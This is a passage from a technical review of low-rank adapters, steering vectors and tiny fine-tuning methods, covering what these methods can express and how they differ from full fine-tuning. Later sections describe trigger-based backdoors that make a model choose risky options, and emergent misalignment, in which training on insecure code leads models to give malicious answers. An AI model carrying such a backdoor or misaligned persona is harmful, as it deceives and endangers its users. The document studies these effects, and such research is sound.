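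Giannou and colleagues proved a more extreme version. Suppose the target is a d-by-d weight matrix M. Put a vector of d² gains γ between two frozen random matrices, W₁ with d² rows and W₂ with d² columns. Their combined effect is

W₂ · diag(γ) · W₁ = Σ γ(i) · u(i) v(i)ᵀ

where u(i) is a column of W₂ and v(i) a row of W₁. This is a weighted sum of d² random matrices. With probability 1 those matrices are linearly independent, so some choice of gains gives exactly M. The ReLU between the two layers, which sets negative values to zero, does no harm if the shifts are large enough to keep its inputs positive. Repeating this for every layer reproduces any fully connected ReLU network on bounded inputs, using a random network twice as deep and, in every other layer, d times as wide.

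The theorem guarantees that suitable gains exist, but not that training would find them, and it doesn't cover transformers. It also requires the random network to have layers a million wide to copy a network of width 1,000. A pretrained model has far fewer gains, and 4,096 of them cannot independently set the 16.8 million entries of a square matrix. When training 100,000 biases improves a model's mathematics within 200 steps, the improvement must therefore depend heavily on pretrained features. But the improvement alone doesn't show how much of the skill was already there and how much training the biases assembled from simpler parts.

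Frankle and colleagues also found that when they trained only BatchNorm in the 110-layer network, 27% of the gains ended up within 0.01 of zero. Setting those gains to exactly zero didn't affect accuracy, so training had switched off more than a quarter of the network's random features. When they trained all the parameters, only 4% of the gains were that small. There was little need to discard features when the other weights could change too, so gains trained alone are a poor guide to what gains do in full training.

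## Low-rank adapters: what they restrict and how small they can be

A low-rank adapter is more flexible than a trained gain or bias. It can read from any direction in a matrix's input and write to any direction in its output, limited only by the number of these input-output pairs. Hu and colleagues introduced LoRA in 2021, and it is now the usual way to fine-tune a large model with limited computing resources. Researchers have since made adapters with one pair per matrix, and even one with 13 trainable numbers for a whole model. Many researchers think the success of such small adapters means that fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model can already do.

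### The low-rank update

In the notation of Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an AI company's study of the method, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

W stays frozen. B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a fixed scaling constant. For a square matrix of width 4,096, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in W. Rank-1 adapters on all the weight matrices of Llama 3.1 8B have about 3 million in total.

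If b(i) is a column of B and a(i) the matching row of A, the adapter changes the matrix's output for an input x by

(α/r) · Σ (a(i) · x) b(i)

With rank 1, the adapter adds α(a · x)b, which is a fixed vector b scaled by α and by how far the input x points along a. For example, if α = 1, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 2), the adapter adds (0, 6) for the input (3, 5), (0, −2) for (−1, 5), and nothing for (0, 5).

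Training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapted model is at first identical to the pretrained one. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, a rank-1 adapter has the gradients

∂L/∂b = α(a · x)g and ∂L/∂a = α(b · g)x

Since b starts at zero, a has no gradient on the first step. That step changes only b, the adapter's output direction, while a, its input direction, keeps its random initial value until later steps.

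### What the rank limits

For any one matrix, all the changes that an adapter makes to the output lie in a space of at most r dimensions, and inputs perpendicular to every a(i) pass through as before. That is the whole restriction. A rank-1 update usually changes every entry of W, and it can be as large as training makes it. Adapters can also sit in every layer, where their ranks add up. With two linear layers, the change in their product is

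(W₂ + Δ₂)(W₁ + Δ₁) − W₂W₁ = W₂Δ₁ + Δ₂(W₁ + Δ₁)

Each term on the right has rank at most r, so the change as a whole can have rank 2r.

In a real network, later nonlinear steps can spread the change in the hidden states into many more directions. Prasanth K (2026) measured this on Gemma-2-9B in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, training adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the attention matrices with 10,000 instruction-following examples and α/r fixed at 2. The table gives the mean Euclidean distance and the CKA between the hidden states of the pretrained and adapted models.

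| Layer | Distance, rank 4 | Distance, rank 32 | CKA, rank 4 | CKA, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.1 | 22.3 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 18 | 61.3 | 73.9 | 0.987 | 0.960 |
| 22 | 80.7 | 93.5 | 0.983 | 0.955 |
| 38 | 321.1 | 330.8 | 0.938 | 0.950 |

Depth matters far more than rank. Raising the rank eightfold increases the distance at layer 38 by only 3%. CKA falls as the rank rises in the middle layers, but at layer 38 it is slightly higher with rank 32 than with rank 4. The distance grows eighteenfold from layer 5 to layer 38, which overstates the effect of depth because the residual stream itself usually grows with depth. That growth doesn't explain the fall in CKA with depth.

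Prasanth K treats the difference between the two models' hidden states as exactly BAx, the adapter's own contribution. This is wrong when many layers have adapters, because the difference at layer 38 also includes changes carried forward from earlier layers. He also concludes that adapters use directions unlike the pretrained model's features. He trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into many candidate features, on the differences and compared its 16,384 directions with those of an autoencoder trained on the pretrained model. The best matches had an average cosine of 0.071, which he compares with an expected value of zero for random vectors. Zero is the expected value for a single random pair, but the best of 16,384 random matches in 3,584 dimensions would average about 0.067, so his figure is barely above chance. The adapter's features may be unrelated to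 the pretrained model's, or many of the autoencoder's directions may never have moved far from their random starting points.

The experiment used one random seed, and the adapted models gave the same outputs as the pretrained model on test prompts. The identical outputs are hard to reconcile with the lower training loss, and they mean that the change in representations can't be linked to a change in behaviour.

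### The rank needed to match another model

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, asked how much rank an adapter needs to turn one network into another. They began with L linear layers whose product should equal a target matrix. Let E be the target minus the product of the frozen matrices. If the matrices meet a mild invertibility condition, the smallest error that adapters of rank R can reach is

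σ(RL + 1) of E

which means the (RL + 1)th largest singular value of E. (Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in each of a set of perpendicular directions, and the number of nonzero ones is the rank.) The error is zero once RL is at least the rank of E. Twenty layers with rank-1 adapters can therefore make any correction of rank 20.

For fully connected ReLU networks of width D, they proved that a frozen network with L layers can match any target with fewer layers, L̄, if

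R ≥ D · L̄ / L

when L is a multiple of L̄. The proof assigns L/L̄ frozen layers to each target layer, neutralises the ReLUs inside each group with large biases, as Giannou and colleagues did, and then applies the linear result. A frozen network of width 1,024 and 32 layers can match any four-layer target of the same width with rank-128 adapters. These have 8.4 million parameters, twice as many as the target itself. The frozen network can even have random weights. If it already resembles the target, so that each E has low rank, smaller adapters are enough.

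Training the final layers has no such guarantee. Zeng and Lee proved that if the first layer is random and frozen, then with probability 1 no choice of weights in all the later layers exactly matches a given one-layer target. The frozen ReLUs set some values to zero, and later layers cannot recover that information. This explains why LoRA can succeed where head-only training fails, but any method that changes the first layer would have the same advantage. The advantage also matters less when pretraining has given the first layer useful features.

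Like Giannou and colleagues' theorem, this one doesn't show that training would find the right values, and it also lets the biases change. For transformers without residual connections, Zeng and Lee proved that adapters whose rank is half the embedding width can match any target of the same size. An adapter of that rank has as many parameters as the square matrix it adapts, so it saves no parameters. In theory, though, LoRA with enough rank can build a new function from random weights, so its success doesn't by itself show that the model already had the ability. An argument for that has to rest on how small the adapter is.

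### When an adapter acts as a constant vector

The weight a · x in a rank-1 adapter varies with the input, but it may not vary much. Write x as the average input m plus a deviation δ. The adapter then adds

α(a · m)b + α(a · δ)b

The first part is the same for every input. If a · x has an average much larger than its spread, the second part is negligible and the adapter is in effect a bias. In the small example above, the adapter adds between (0, 5.8) and (0, 6.2) for all inputs whose first coordinate lies between 2.9 and 3.1. Such an adapter is a steering vector when the adapted matrix writes to the residual stream, and it would be a query bias on a query matrix.

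Training can push an adapter this way from its first step. The gradient for a constant vector at the same place would be g, and the gradient for b is α(a · x)g. When a · x is nearly the same for all training inputs, the two gradients are proportional, so the adapter starts out learning the same vector as bias-only training.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found adapters that behave much like this. They studied cases where fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B had surprisingly broad effects. One model, trained on the distances from "City 12345" to other cities, could afterwards name the real city and answer questions about it. Others learned to pick the risky (or safe) option in a series of choices, or to predict the outputs of an unnamed function, and could then describe what they had learned. An adapter on the feed-forward output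 matrix of a single layer was enough to produce these effects. On the city and function tasks, it generalised, whereas adapters on all layers did not.

These adapters had rank 64, so each could have added vectors in up to 64 independent directions. Wang and colleagues recorded the vectors each adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors had an absolute cosine close to 1, so each adapter used essentially one direction. But absolute cosine doesn't depend on sign or length, so the result would be the same for an adapter that added a vector b to some inputs and −b to others, or one whose strength varied widely.

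Adding the extracted direction at a constant strength is a better test. On the function task, adding it in early layers reproduced the generalisation, though less reliably and more weakly than the adapter did. Vectors trained directly matched or beat the adapters on the city, function and risk tests. For the city and function tasks, Wang and colleagues added the vector only at the code name, so the intervention was conditional even though the vector was constant.

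They also tried a backdoor task, which seems to need more than a constant. The model had to choose the risky option when a trigger appeared in the prompt and the safe one otherwise. A single vector, always added at the last token, learned this almost perfectly on unseen examples. Attention makes it possible. Leaving out normalisation and scaling, a vector s at the last token changes that token's query by W(Q)s, and so changes the attention score for an earlier token with key k by

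k · W(Q)s

This differs from token to token. If the trigger's key lines up with the change, the last token attends more to the trigger when it is present and receives information from it that favours risk. The backdoor stopped working when Wang and colleagues restored the original queries at the last token in every layer, which supports this explanation.

The backdoor result is weaker evidence about LoRA itself. The cosine measurements didn't cover this task, so it isn't clear that the adapter had also learned a constant vector. Neither the adapter nor the vector produced the broader effect that makes the task interesting, the model's ability to report having a backdoor, and both scored below the untrained model on that test.

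Training can find more than one vector that works. Five training runs on the same function gave vectors that pointed in quite different directions. But when Sinii and colleagues trained new reasoning vectors for two middle layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and required them to be perpendicular to the original ones, the new vectors did worse.

### One direction for self-description

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended the test to other behaviours and used adapters of rank as low as 1. They fine-tuned models to take financial risks, to write insecure code (a narrow task that causes broad misbehaviour, known as emergent misalignment), or to play a game of getting the user to say a secret word. They then asked the models about their own tendencies or the secret word. The table gives the share of answers that correctly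 described the trained behaviour.

| Intervention | Risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-rank adapters, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter, one matrix | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Main direction of the rank-1 adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A rank-1 adapter on one output matrix can write in only one direction, so it is expected that its effect has one main direction. It is more informative that adding a constant amount of that direction works nearly as well as adding an amount that depends on the input. The paper doesn't give the untrained models' scores, so recovery can't be calculated. The nearest substitutes are the scores of between 0.10 and 0.22 from adding a vector trained for risk to a model answering questions about code, or the reverse.

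Bozoukov and colleagues call this self-awareness, which is more doubtful. One of their questions asks the model to say in a single word whether it prefers risk or safety. A vector that made the word "risk" more likely in any context would pass this test. Something similar seems to have happened in Wang and colleagues' cautious models, where the output head mapped the extracted direction to words such as "lowering", "reductions" and "cautious".

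Testing whether the input-dependent weight matters requires comparing a constant vector with an adapter of the same size. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) does this for models that generate images. The adapter recovered detectably more of the gain than the vectors after supervised fine-tuning, but there was no detectable difference after reinforcement learning. Vectors trained directly by reinforcement learning exceeded the gains of the fully tuned models. The input-dependent weight thus seems to matter more when a model has to reproduce particular examples than when training only rewards good results.

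### Rank-1 adapters for reasoning

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) applied rank-1 adapters to a much harder task. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 long worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They adapted all seven weight matrices in each of the 64 layers. The resulting 448 adapters have fewer than 10 million parameters in total, under 0.03% of the model.

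| Test | Untrained | Rank-1 adapters | Full fine-tuning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so its 73% is a gain of eight problems with the adapters, compared with 11 with full fine-tuning. On the other two tests, which are larger, the adapters also achieved most of full fine-tuning's gain.

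Each adapter is rank-1, but there is one for each adapted matrix, so the model as a whole gets 448 reading directions and 448 writing directions. Each adapter's a · x is a single number per token, which makes it easy to see when the adapter is active. Another language model rated 22% of the adapters as responding to one clear concept. One was active on the word "Wait", which often begins a reconsideration in this kind of reasoning. Ward and colleagues tried to steer the model with individual writing directions, but the results were inconclusive, and a noticeable effect required more than 50 times the normal strength. So these adapters probably work together, and nothing suggests that a single constant vector could replace them.

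Ward and colleagues also switched off parts of the finished adapter. Without the attention parts, the model did worse than with the full adapter but better than the original model. Without the feed-forward parts, it did poorly on all three tests and fell below the original model on one. The feed-forward parts therefore matter more in this adapter. However, the attention parts had been trained to work alongside them, so the second result doesn't show how well attention adapters could do if trained alone.

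### Reasoning with 13 parameters

A rank-1 adapter still has thousands of parameters per matrix. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, found a way around that minimum with a method they call TinyLoRA. It first breaks the frozen matrix W down into its singular directions and keeps only the strongest few, in matrices U, Σ and V. The adapted matrix is

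W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vₙPₙ)Vᵀ

where the P matrices are small, random and frozen. Training sets only the weights v₁ to vₙ, and many matrices can share the same weights. A whole model can then have as few as one trainable parameter.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. With 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, it reached 91%. The size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives two untrained scores. The text gives 76%, which makes the gain 15 points, but the main results table gives 88.2%, along with 91.8% for 13 parameters and 91.7% for full fine-tuning. The settings may differ, since the models in the table trained on harder problems and their baselines come from another paper. However, the table also lists 76.0% as the untrained score of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, so the figure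 in the text may belong to that model.

The averages over six maths tests leave more room for improvement:

| Model | Trained parameters | Average score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 40.3 | 0% |
| | 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| | 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| | All | 55.2 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | 37.2 | 0% |
| | 196 | 43.7 | 29% |
| | 392 | 52.8 | 70% |
| | All | 59.5 | 100% |

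Training a few hundred parameters recovers most of the gain in both models, but training only 196 works much better in one than in the other. Larger models needed fewer parameters to reach the same share of full fine-tuning's performance. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models, and barely improved when fewer than five were trained. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

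Morris and colleagues estimate that supervised training on written solutions needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning does for the same performance. From the 76% baseline, supervised training reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 91% and 95% respectively. They found that supervised training worked best with at least a million parameters.

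They explain the gap by how much the model has to absorb under each method. Supervised training trains the model to predict every token of someone else's solution, including wording that has nothing to do with getting the answer right. In reinforcement learning, the only signal is whether each of the model's own solutions was correct, which is at most one bit per solution. Thinking Machines had similarly calculated that the rewards from a run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each carry at most 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of parameters in rank-1 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison changes both the training signal and who wrote the solutions. Supervised training on the model's own correct solutions would separate the two.

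The adapter with 13 trained weights can alter nearly every entry of the matrices it touches, because each trained weight scales a random combination of strong singular directions in many matrices. It restricts training to a 13-dimensional set of possible updates but doesn't single out any part of the network.

### Eliciting an ability or teaching one

The idea of searching a small random space goes back to work on intrinsic dimension. Li and colleagues proposed the measure in 2018, and Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta applied it to the fine-tuning of language models in 2020. They wrote the parameters as

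θ = θ₀ + Pz

where P is a fixed random matrix and z is a short vector, and trained only z. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest length of z that reaches a chosen share of full performance, such as 90%. It turned out to be small for pretrained models, which encouraged the development of low-rank methods. TinyLoRA is a more structured version, with random combinations drawn from the matrix's own strongest directions.

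Small adapters limit what fine-tuning can have added. Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, so training could only pick one of 2²⁰⁸ models that the pretrained weights and the fixed random matrices had already determined. A table of arithmetic facts or a detailed new procedure would not fit in 208 bits, so most of what the model uses to solve the problems must come from pretraining.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, formalise this argument by defining the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a chosen score. Nobody can compute that length exactly, but any working program gives an upper bound. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, while none of the untuned models in the study scored above 29.6%.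 As a control, they also tested Olmo3-7B with randomly initialised weights, and their best method scored 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pretraining.

Two other papers use the amount of training needed to distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovers up to half of full fine-tuning's gain, and that training thousands to tens of thousands recovers 95%. *Bits That Count* reports controlled experiments in which reaching the same performance takes orders of magnitude less information when the model already has the relevant knowledge than when it doesn't.

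Sinii and colleagues also moved their reasoning vectors between related models and measured the gain as a share of what the receiving model got from its own vectors. Vectors from Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of that gain, as one would expect if both models had inherited the same usable directions. But most other transfers gave much less, and one made the receiving model worse.

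All this supports the view that small adapters rely on what pretraining provides, but the finished ability need not have existed before fine-tuning. A few bits can connect two existing computations that had never worked together, and the combination may do something that neither did alone. Frankle and colleagues' image classifier built on random weights is an extreme example, though it had thousands of trainable parameters.

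The change that produces the score may also be quite shallow. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training mainly altered its style, perhaps by making its answers longer. Putting "To" at the start of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers had a similar effect without any training. In such cases, the result is better described as elicitation than as "learning to reason".

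An update with a short description can also change much of the model. Some of Vergara-Browne and colleagues' programs contain a few compressed training examples and instructions to fine-tune the whole model on them, which may change every weight and most hidden states. Good performance can also require a long program. Starting from its pretrained checkpoint, the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with programs of about 6 gigabytes. After the developers' own post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference to the score. The data for that post-training included GSM8K's training problems, which may partly explain why much shorter programs were enough.

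Linear decoding is also not a good way to decide what counts as already present. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output head of Olmo3-7B, as Chen and colleagues had done with Llama 2, the resulting program was neither short nor accurate, and shorter programs of other kinds did better.

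## Whether low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning learn the same thing

A low-rank adapter is much easier to analyse than a full update, so researchers often study an adapter and draw conclusions about fine-tuning in general. This works if limiting the rank removes some parts of the full solution and leaves the others unchanged, but not if training under the limit finds a different solution, as it did in the two-parameter model when only one parameter could change. Low-rank and full fine-tuning reach the same loss under a wide range of conditions, but they change the weights differently, and in at least one case the resulting models also behave differently.

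### When the two methods reach the same loss

The early evidence was mixed. According to the review in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), Hu and colleagues found that adapters of rank 1 to 8 matched or beat full fine-tuning on GPT-3, while in a comparison on more than 100 tasks, LoRA scored about two points below full fine-tuning on the smaller T5-base. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) reported the best-known negative result. On Llama 2 7B, adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning in both instruction tuning and continued pretraining, and rank 256 caught up only in instruction tuning. Accounting for 90% of the variance in the full fine-tuning update took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter.

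In 2025, Thinking Machines ran a more systematic comparison on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using adapters of ranks 1 to 512. It tried a range of learning rates in every condition and measured loss instead of benchmark scores. On instruction-following and reasoning data, high-rank adapters had nearly the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters followed that curve at first, then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks, which the company interprets as the adapter running out of capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues' result in continued pretraining is consistent with that interpretation, because continued pretraining uses far more data than a typical adapter can absorb.

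How closely LoRA matches full fine-tuning depends on which matrices it adapts, the learning rate and the batch size. Adapters on the attention matrices alone, which Hu and colleagues had recommended, did clearly worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices, even with equal numbers of parameters (about 0.25 billion each in Llama 3.1 8B). The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning and hardly depended on the rank. A comparison that uses one learning rate for both methods therefore puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. With large batches, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at every rank, though both methods did best with small batches.

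For the match early in training, Thinking Machines offers an explanation based on work by Malladi and colleagues. A small gradient step on one token changes the log-probability of another in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. For a single weight matrix under full fine-tuning, this product is

(x · x′)(g · g′)

where x and x′ are the matrix's inputs for the two tokens, and g and g′ are the gradients with respect to its outputs. In LoRA, B starts at zero, so only B learns at first, and the product becomes

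(α/r)² (Ax · Ax′)(g · g′)

The adapter matrix A is random, and random projections preserve dot products on average, up to a constant factor. What a model learns from one token therefore carries over to other tokens in much the same way with low-rank adapters as with full fine-tuning, as long as the adapters cover the layers with most of the parameters.

That argument applies only while B is small. *LoRA-Pro* (2024) shows what happens later by rewriting a LoRA step as a step on the full matrix. If G is the full gradient and η the step size, a small step on A and B changes the adapted matrix by approximately

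−η(α/r)² (GAᵀA + BBᵀG)

In full fine-tuning, one small gradient step changes a weight matrix by −ηG, where η is the learning rate and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to that matrix. With a low-rank adapter BA of rank r, the step changes the adapted matrix by approximately −η(GAᵀA + BBᵀG). The first term keeps only the part of the gradient that acts on input directions spanned by the rows of A, and the second keeps only the part that affects output directions spanned by the columns of B, so their sum has rank at most 2r. The second term also grows with the square of B, so the weights change faster along output directions where B is already large. Full fine-tuning lacks this feedback, which is one plausible reason why adapters concentrate their changes in a few strong directions.

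### Intruder dimensions

The clearest sign of this concentration comes from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the input points along v, multiplies the result by the singular value σ, and outputs it in the direction u. The v's are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the u's. The pieces with the largest singular values have the most effect on what the matrix does.

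In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth and colleagues (2024) took the singular value decomposition of weight matrices before and after fine-tuning and compared the left singular vectors. After full fine-tuning, each of the vectors with the largest singular values closely matched one from the pretrained matrix, with a similar singular value. After LoRA, some of the vectors with the largest singular values resembled none from the pretrained matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions.

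A new singular direction can be unlike every pretrained one, even though the pretrained directions together span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, a unit vector u with equal components along every axis has a cosine of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with each axis. Suppose that a pretrained matrix has those axes as its singular directions and no singular value above 1. If an adapter adds 5uuᵀ, the strongest singular direction of the new matrix is almost exactly u, so no pretrained direction is close to it.

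A direction counts as an intruder if it is among the ten strongest in a fine-tuned matrix and its highest cosine similarity with any pretrained direction is below a chosen threshold. In Llama 2 7B, Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders with adapters of rank up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning produced almost none, even at lenient thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. With rank 2,048 on mathematics data, the intruders disappeared and the adapted model looked much like the fully fine-tuned one. Four variants of LoRA also produced intruders.

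The count is a narrow test of similarity because it would miss a large change spread thinly over hundreds of weak directions, which is how full fine-tuning seems to work. It does show that a typical adapter's update isn't a trimmed version of the full one, since the update's strongest directions are ones that full fine-tuning didn't strengthen.

### What intruders do to old abilities

LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues found this even in RoBERTa models that the two methods had trained to equal accuracy, so the difference isn't simply that LoRA learned less. When they varied the learning rate, models with more intruder dimensions had higher loss on pretraining text (rank correlation 0.97), while the number of intruder dimensions had no significant relation to accuracy on the new task. But at high learning rates, the LoRA models had many intruder dimensions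 and forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model.

They then tested whether the intruders cause the forgetting. They took the strongest intruder in each matrix and changed its size without retraining:

W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

λ scales the intruder, so a value of 1 leaves it unchanged and 0 removes it. In a Llama 2 7B model trained on mathematics with rank 256, λ = 0.3 lowered test accuracy by 0.1% and forgetting by 33.3%. In a RoBERTa model trained to recognise duplicate questions, λ = 0.7 lowered forgetting by 33.2% with no loss of accuracy. Making the intruders larger increased forgetting.

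This is good evidence that intruders contribute to forgetting and that the task doesn't need them at full strength. The abstract makes the stronger claim that LoRA's forgetting is "vastly localized" to the intruders, but in the Llama example, two thirds of the forgetting remained after the strongest intruder in each matrix was shrunk by 70%. The control is also weak. Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank pretrained directions of similar strength and found that forgetting increased, but damaging the pretrained part of the matrix would increase forgetting whether or not intruders contribute to it. A better control would shrink an equally large part of the update that lies outside the intruder.

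Intruder dimensions build up when a model learns several tasks in a row. RoBERTa was trained on six tasks in sequence, and the LoRA runs merged a new adapter into the weights after each one. The model lost its earlier abilities faster under LoRA than under full fine-tuning, and fastest at low ranks. Pandey found that BERT lost them more slowly under LoRA, but his adapters had learned much less to begin with.

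### Predicting intruders from the pretrained weights

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out how strong an update has to be to create an intruder. Suppose that W is square with p singular values, and that an adapter adds θuvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors with no special relation to W's own directions. Random-matrix theory predicts a new singular value z, larger than all the old ones, where

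(1/p) Σ z / (z² − σᵢ²) = 1/θ

The left side falls as z rises, so a stronger update produces a higher new singular value. To get a threshold, Xie and Alanwar evaluate the left side slightly above the largest old singular value and take the reciprocal. An update below this threshold gets absorbed into the existing spectrum. The threshold for each matrix depends only on its pretrained weights, so anyone can compute it before training.

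They tested the formula on 18 adapters by scaling each one up and down and recording the scale at which the first intruder appeared. The formula predicted this threshold to within a factor of two for 82% of the matrices. Guessing the adapter's median threshold for every matrix does about as well (83%), though finding the median requires running the scans first. A cruder rule, that the update must exceed the largest pretrained singular value, was within a factor of two for 71% and ranked the matrices slightly better (0.72 against 0.66). The formula separated matrices with intruders from those without quite well, with an AUC of 0.89. Averaging it with a version that ignores outlying singular values raised the share of predictions within a factor of two from 82% to 98%.

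Xie and Alanwar's most useful experiment used artificial updates of equal size. Updates concentrated in one unrelated direction created intruders in every matrix, at the predicted strength, while updates along the strongest pretrained directions created none at any size. An update spread over 16 unrelated directions had to be three times as strong to create an intruder. Full fine-tuning spread its update over the equivalent of about 385 directions in Qwen2.5-7B and 345 in Llama 3.1 8B, and the strongest unrelated direction was 100 to 200 times too weak to create an intruder. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the spreading. But dividing a fixed amount of change evenly among 385 directions makes each only about 20 times weaker than putting it all in one, so the full updates were probably also smaller overall.

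Intruders were also much more common in some models than in others. With rank 256 and the same training recipe, 91% of Mistral 7B's matrices had intruders, compared with 8% to 17% in Qwen and Llama and none in OLMo 2. Halving Mistral's learning rate lowered its share to 27%. The rise in perplexity on ordinary text shrank from 4.71 to 1.12, and accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 64.6% to 68.8%. Too high a learning rate therefore caused many of the intruders in the first run, and a researcher analysing that adapter would have been studying them along with whatever changes helped the model solve maths problems.

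Xie and Alanwar also compared scaling up only the matrices above the threshold with scaling up only those below it, adding the same total amount of change. In Mistral, at twice the trained strength, scaling up the matrices above the threshold raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while scaling up those below it raised perplexity to 39. In Qwen and Llama, scaling up the matrices above the threshold did only about 1.5 times as much damage as scaling up those below it, so the link between intruders and forgetting is much stronger in some models than in others.

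The methods may also differ in which features of the data they learn. *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* reports that full fine-tuning favours simple features whatever the task, while LoRA favours features that were common in the pretraining data. For example, if a keyword and a familiar writing style both predict the right label, full fine-tuning might rely on the keyword and LoRA on the style. The two models could then have equal test scores but fail on different inputs. This kind of difference matters more for interpretation than intruders do, and emergent misalignment may be an example.

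### Emergent misalignment and the one-direction account

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow harmful fine-tuning. They trained models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and none of the answers mentioned the flaws. GPT-4o then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct did so about 5% of the time. Training on secure answers to similar requests had no such effect. Most later work uses their eight test questions and their scoring method. Another language model rates each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence.

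Much of what researchers believe about how emergent misalignment works comes from very small adapters. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced it with a single rank-1 adapter and reported that the direction of the adapter's weights changed suddenly when the model became misaligned. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had similar misalignment directions in their hidden states, and that adding or removing these directions changes behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) reproduced the insecure-code result by adapting one layer. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three separately trained adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model shared three of their five most important attention heads.

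On the resulting account, pretraining leaves a model with a misaligned persona, represented roughly as a direction, and narrow training strengthens it. A single rank-1 adapter can't test this because it can write in only one direction. Miles Wang and others independently supported this account in 2025 by finding such a persona feature in GPT-4o after full fine-tuning.

Researchers still disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They reproduced emergent misalignment with both a single rank-1 adapter and rank-32 adapters throughout the model. At first, training on 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then resisted a second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the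 risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again. They also found no consistent link between changes of direction in the adapter's weights and changes in behaviour, which conflicts with the sudden transition that Turner and colleagues reported.

These results cast more doubt on claims about easy cures and sharp transitions than on the basic effect, which Rao and colleagues reproduced. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) supports the effect with a broader test of eight models and 13 harmful datasets, 12 of which came with harmless answers to the same prompts. The models trained on the harmless answers scored near zero. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, but chance is unlikely to produce such a consistent difference.

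### Insecure code under LoRA and full fine-tuning

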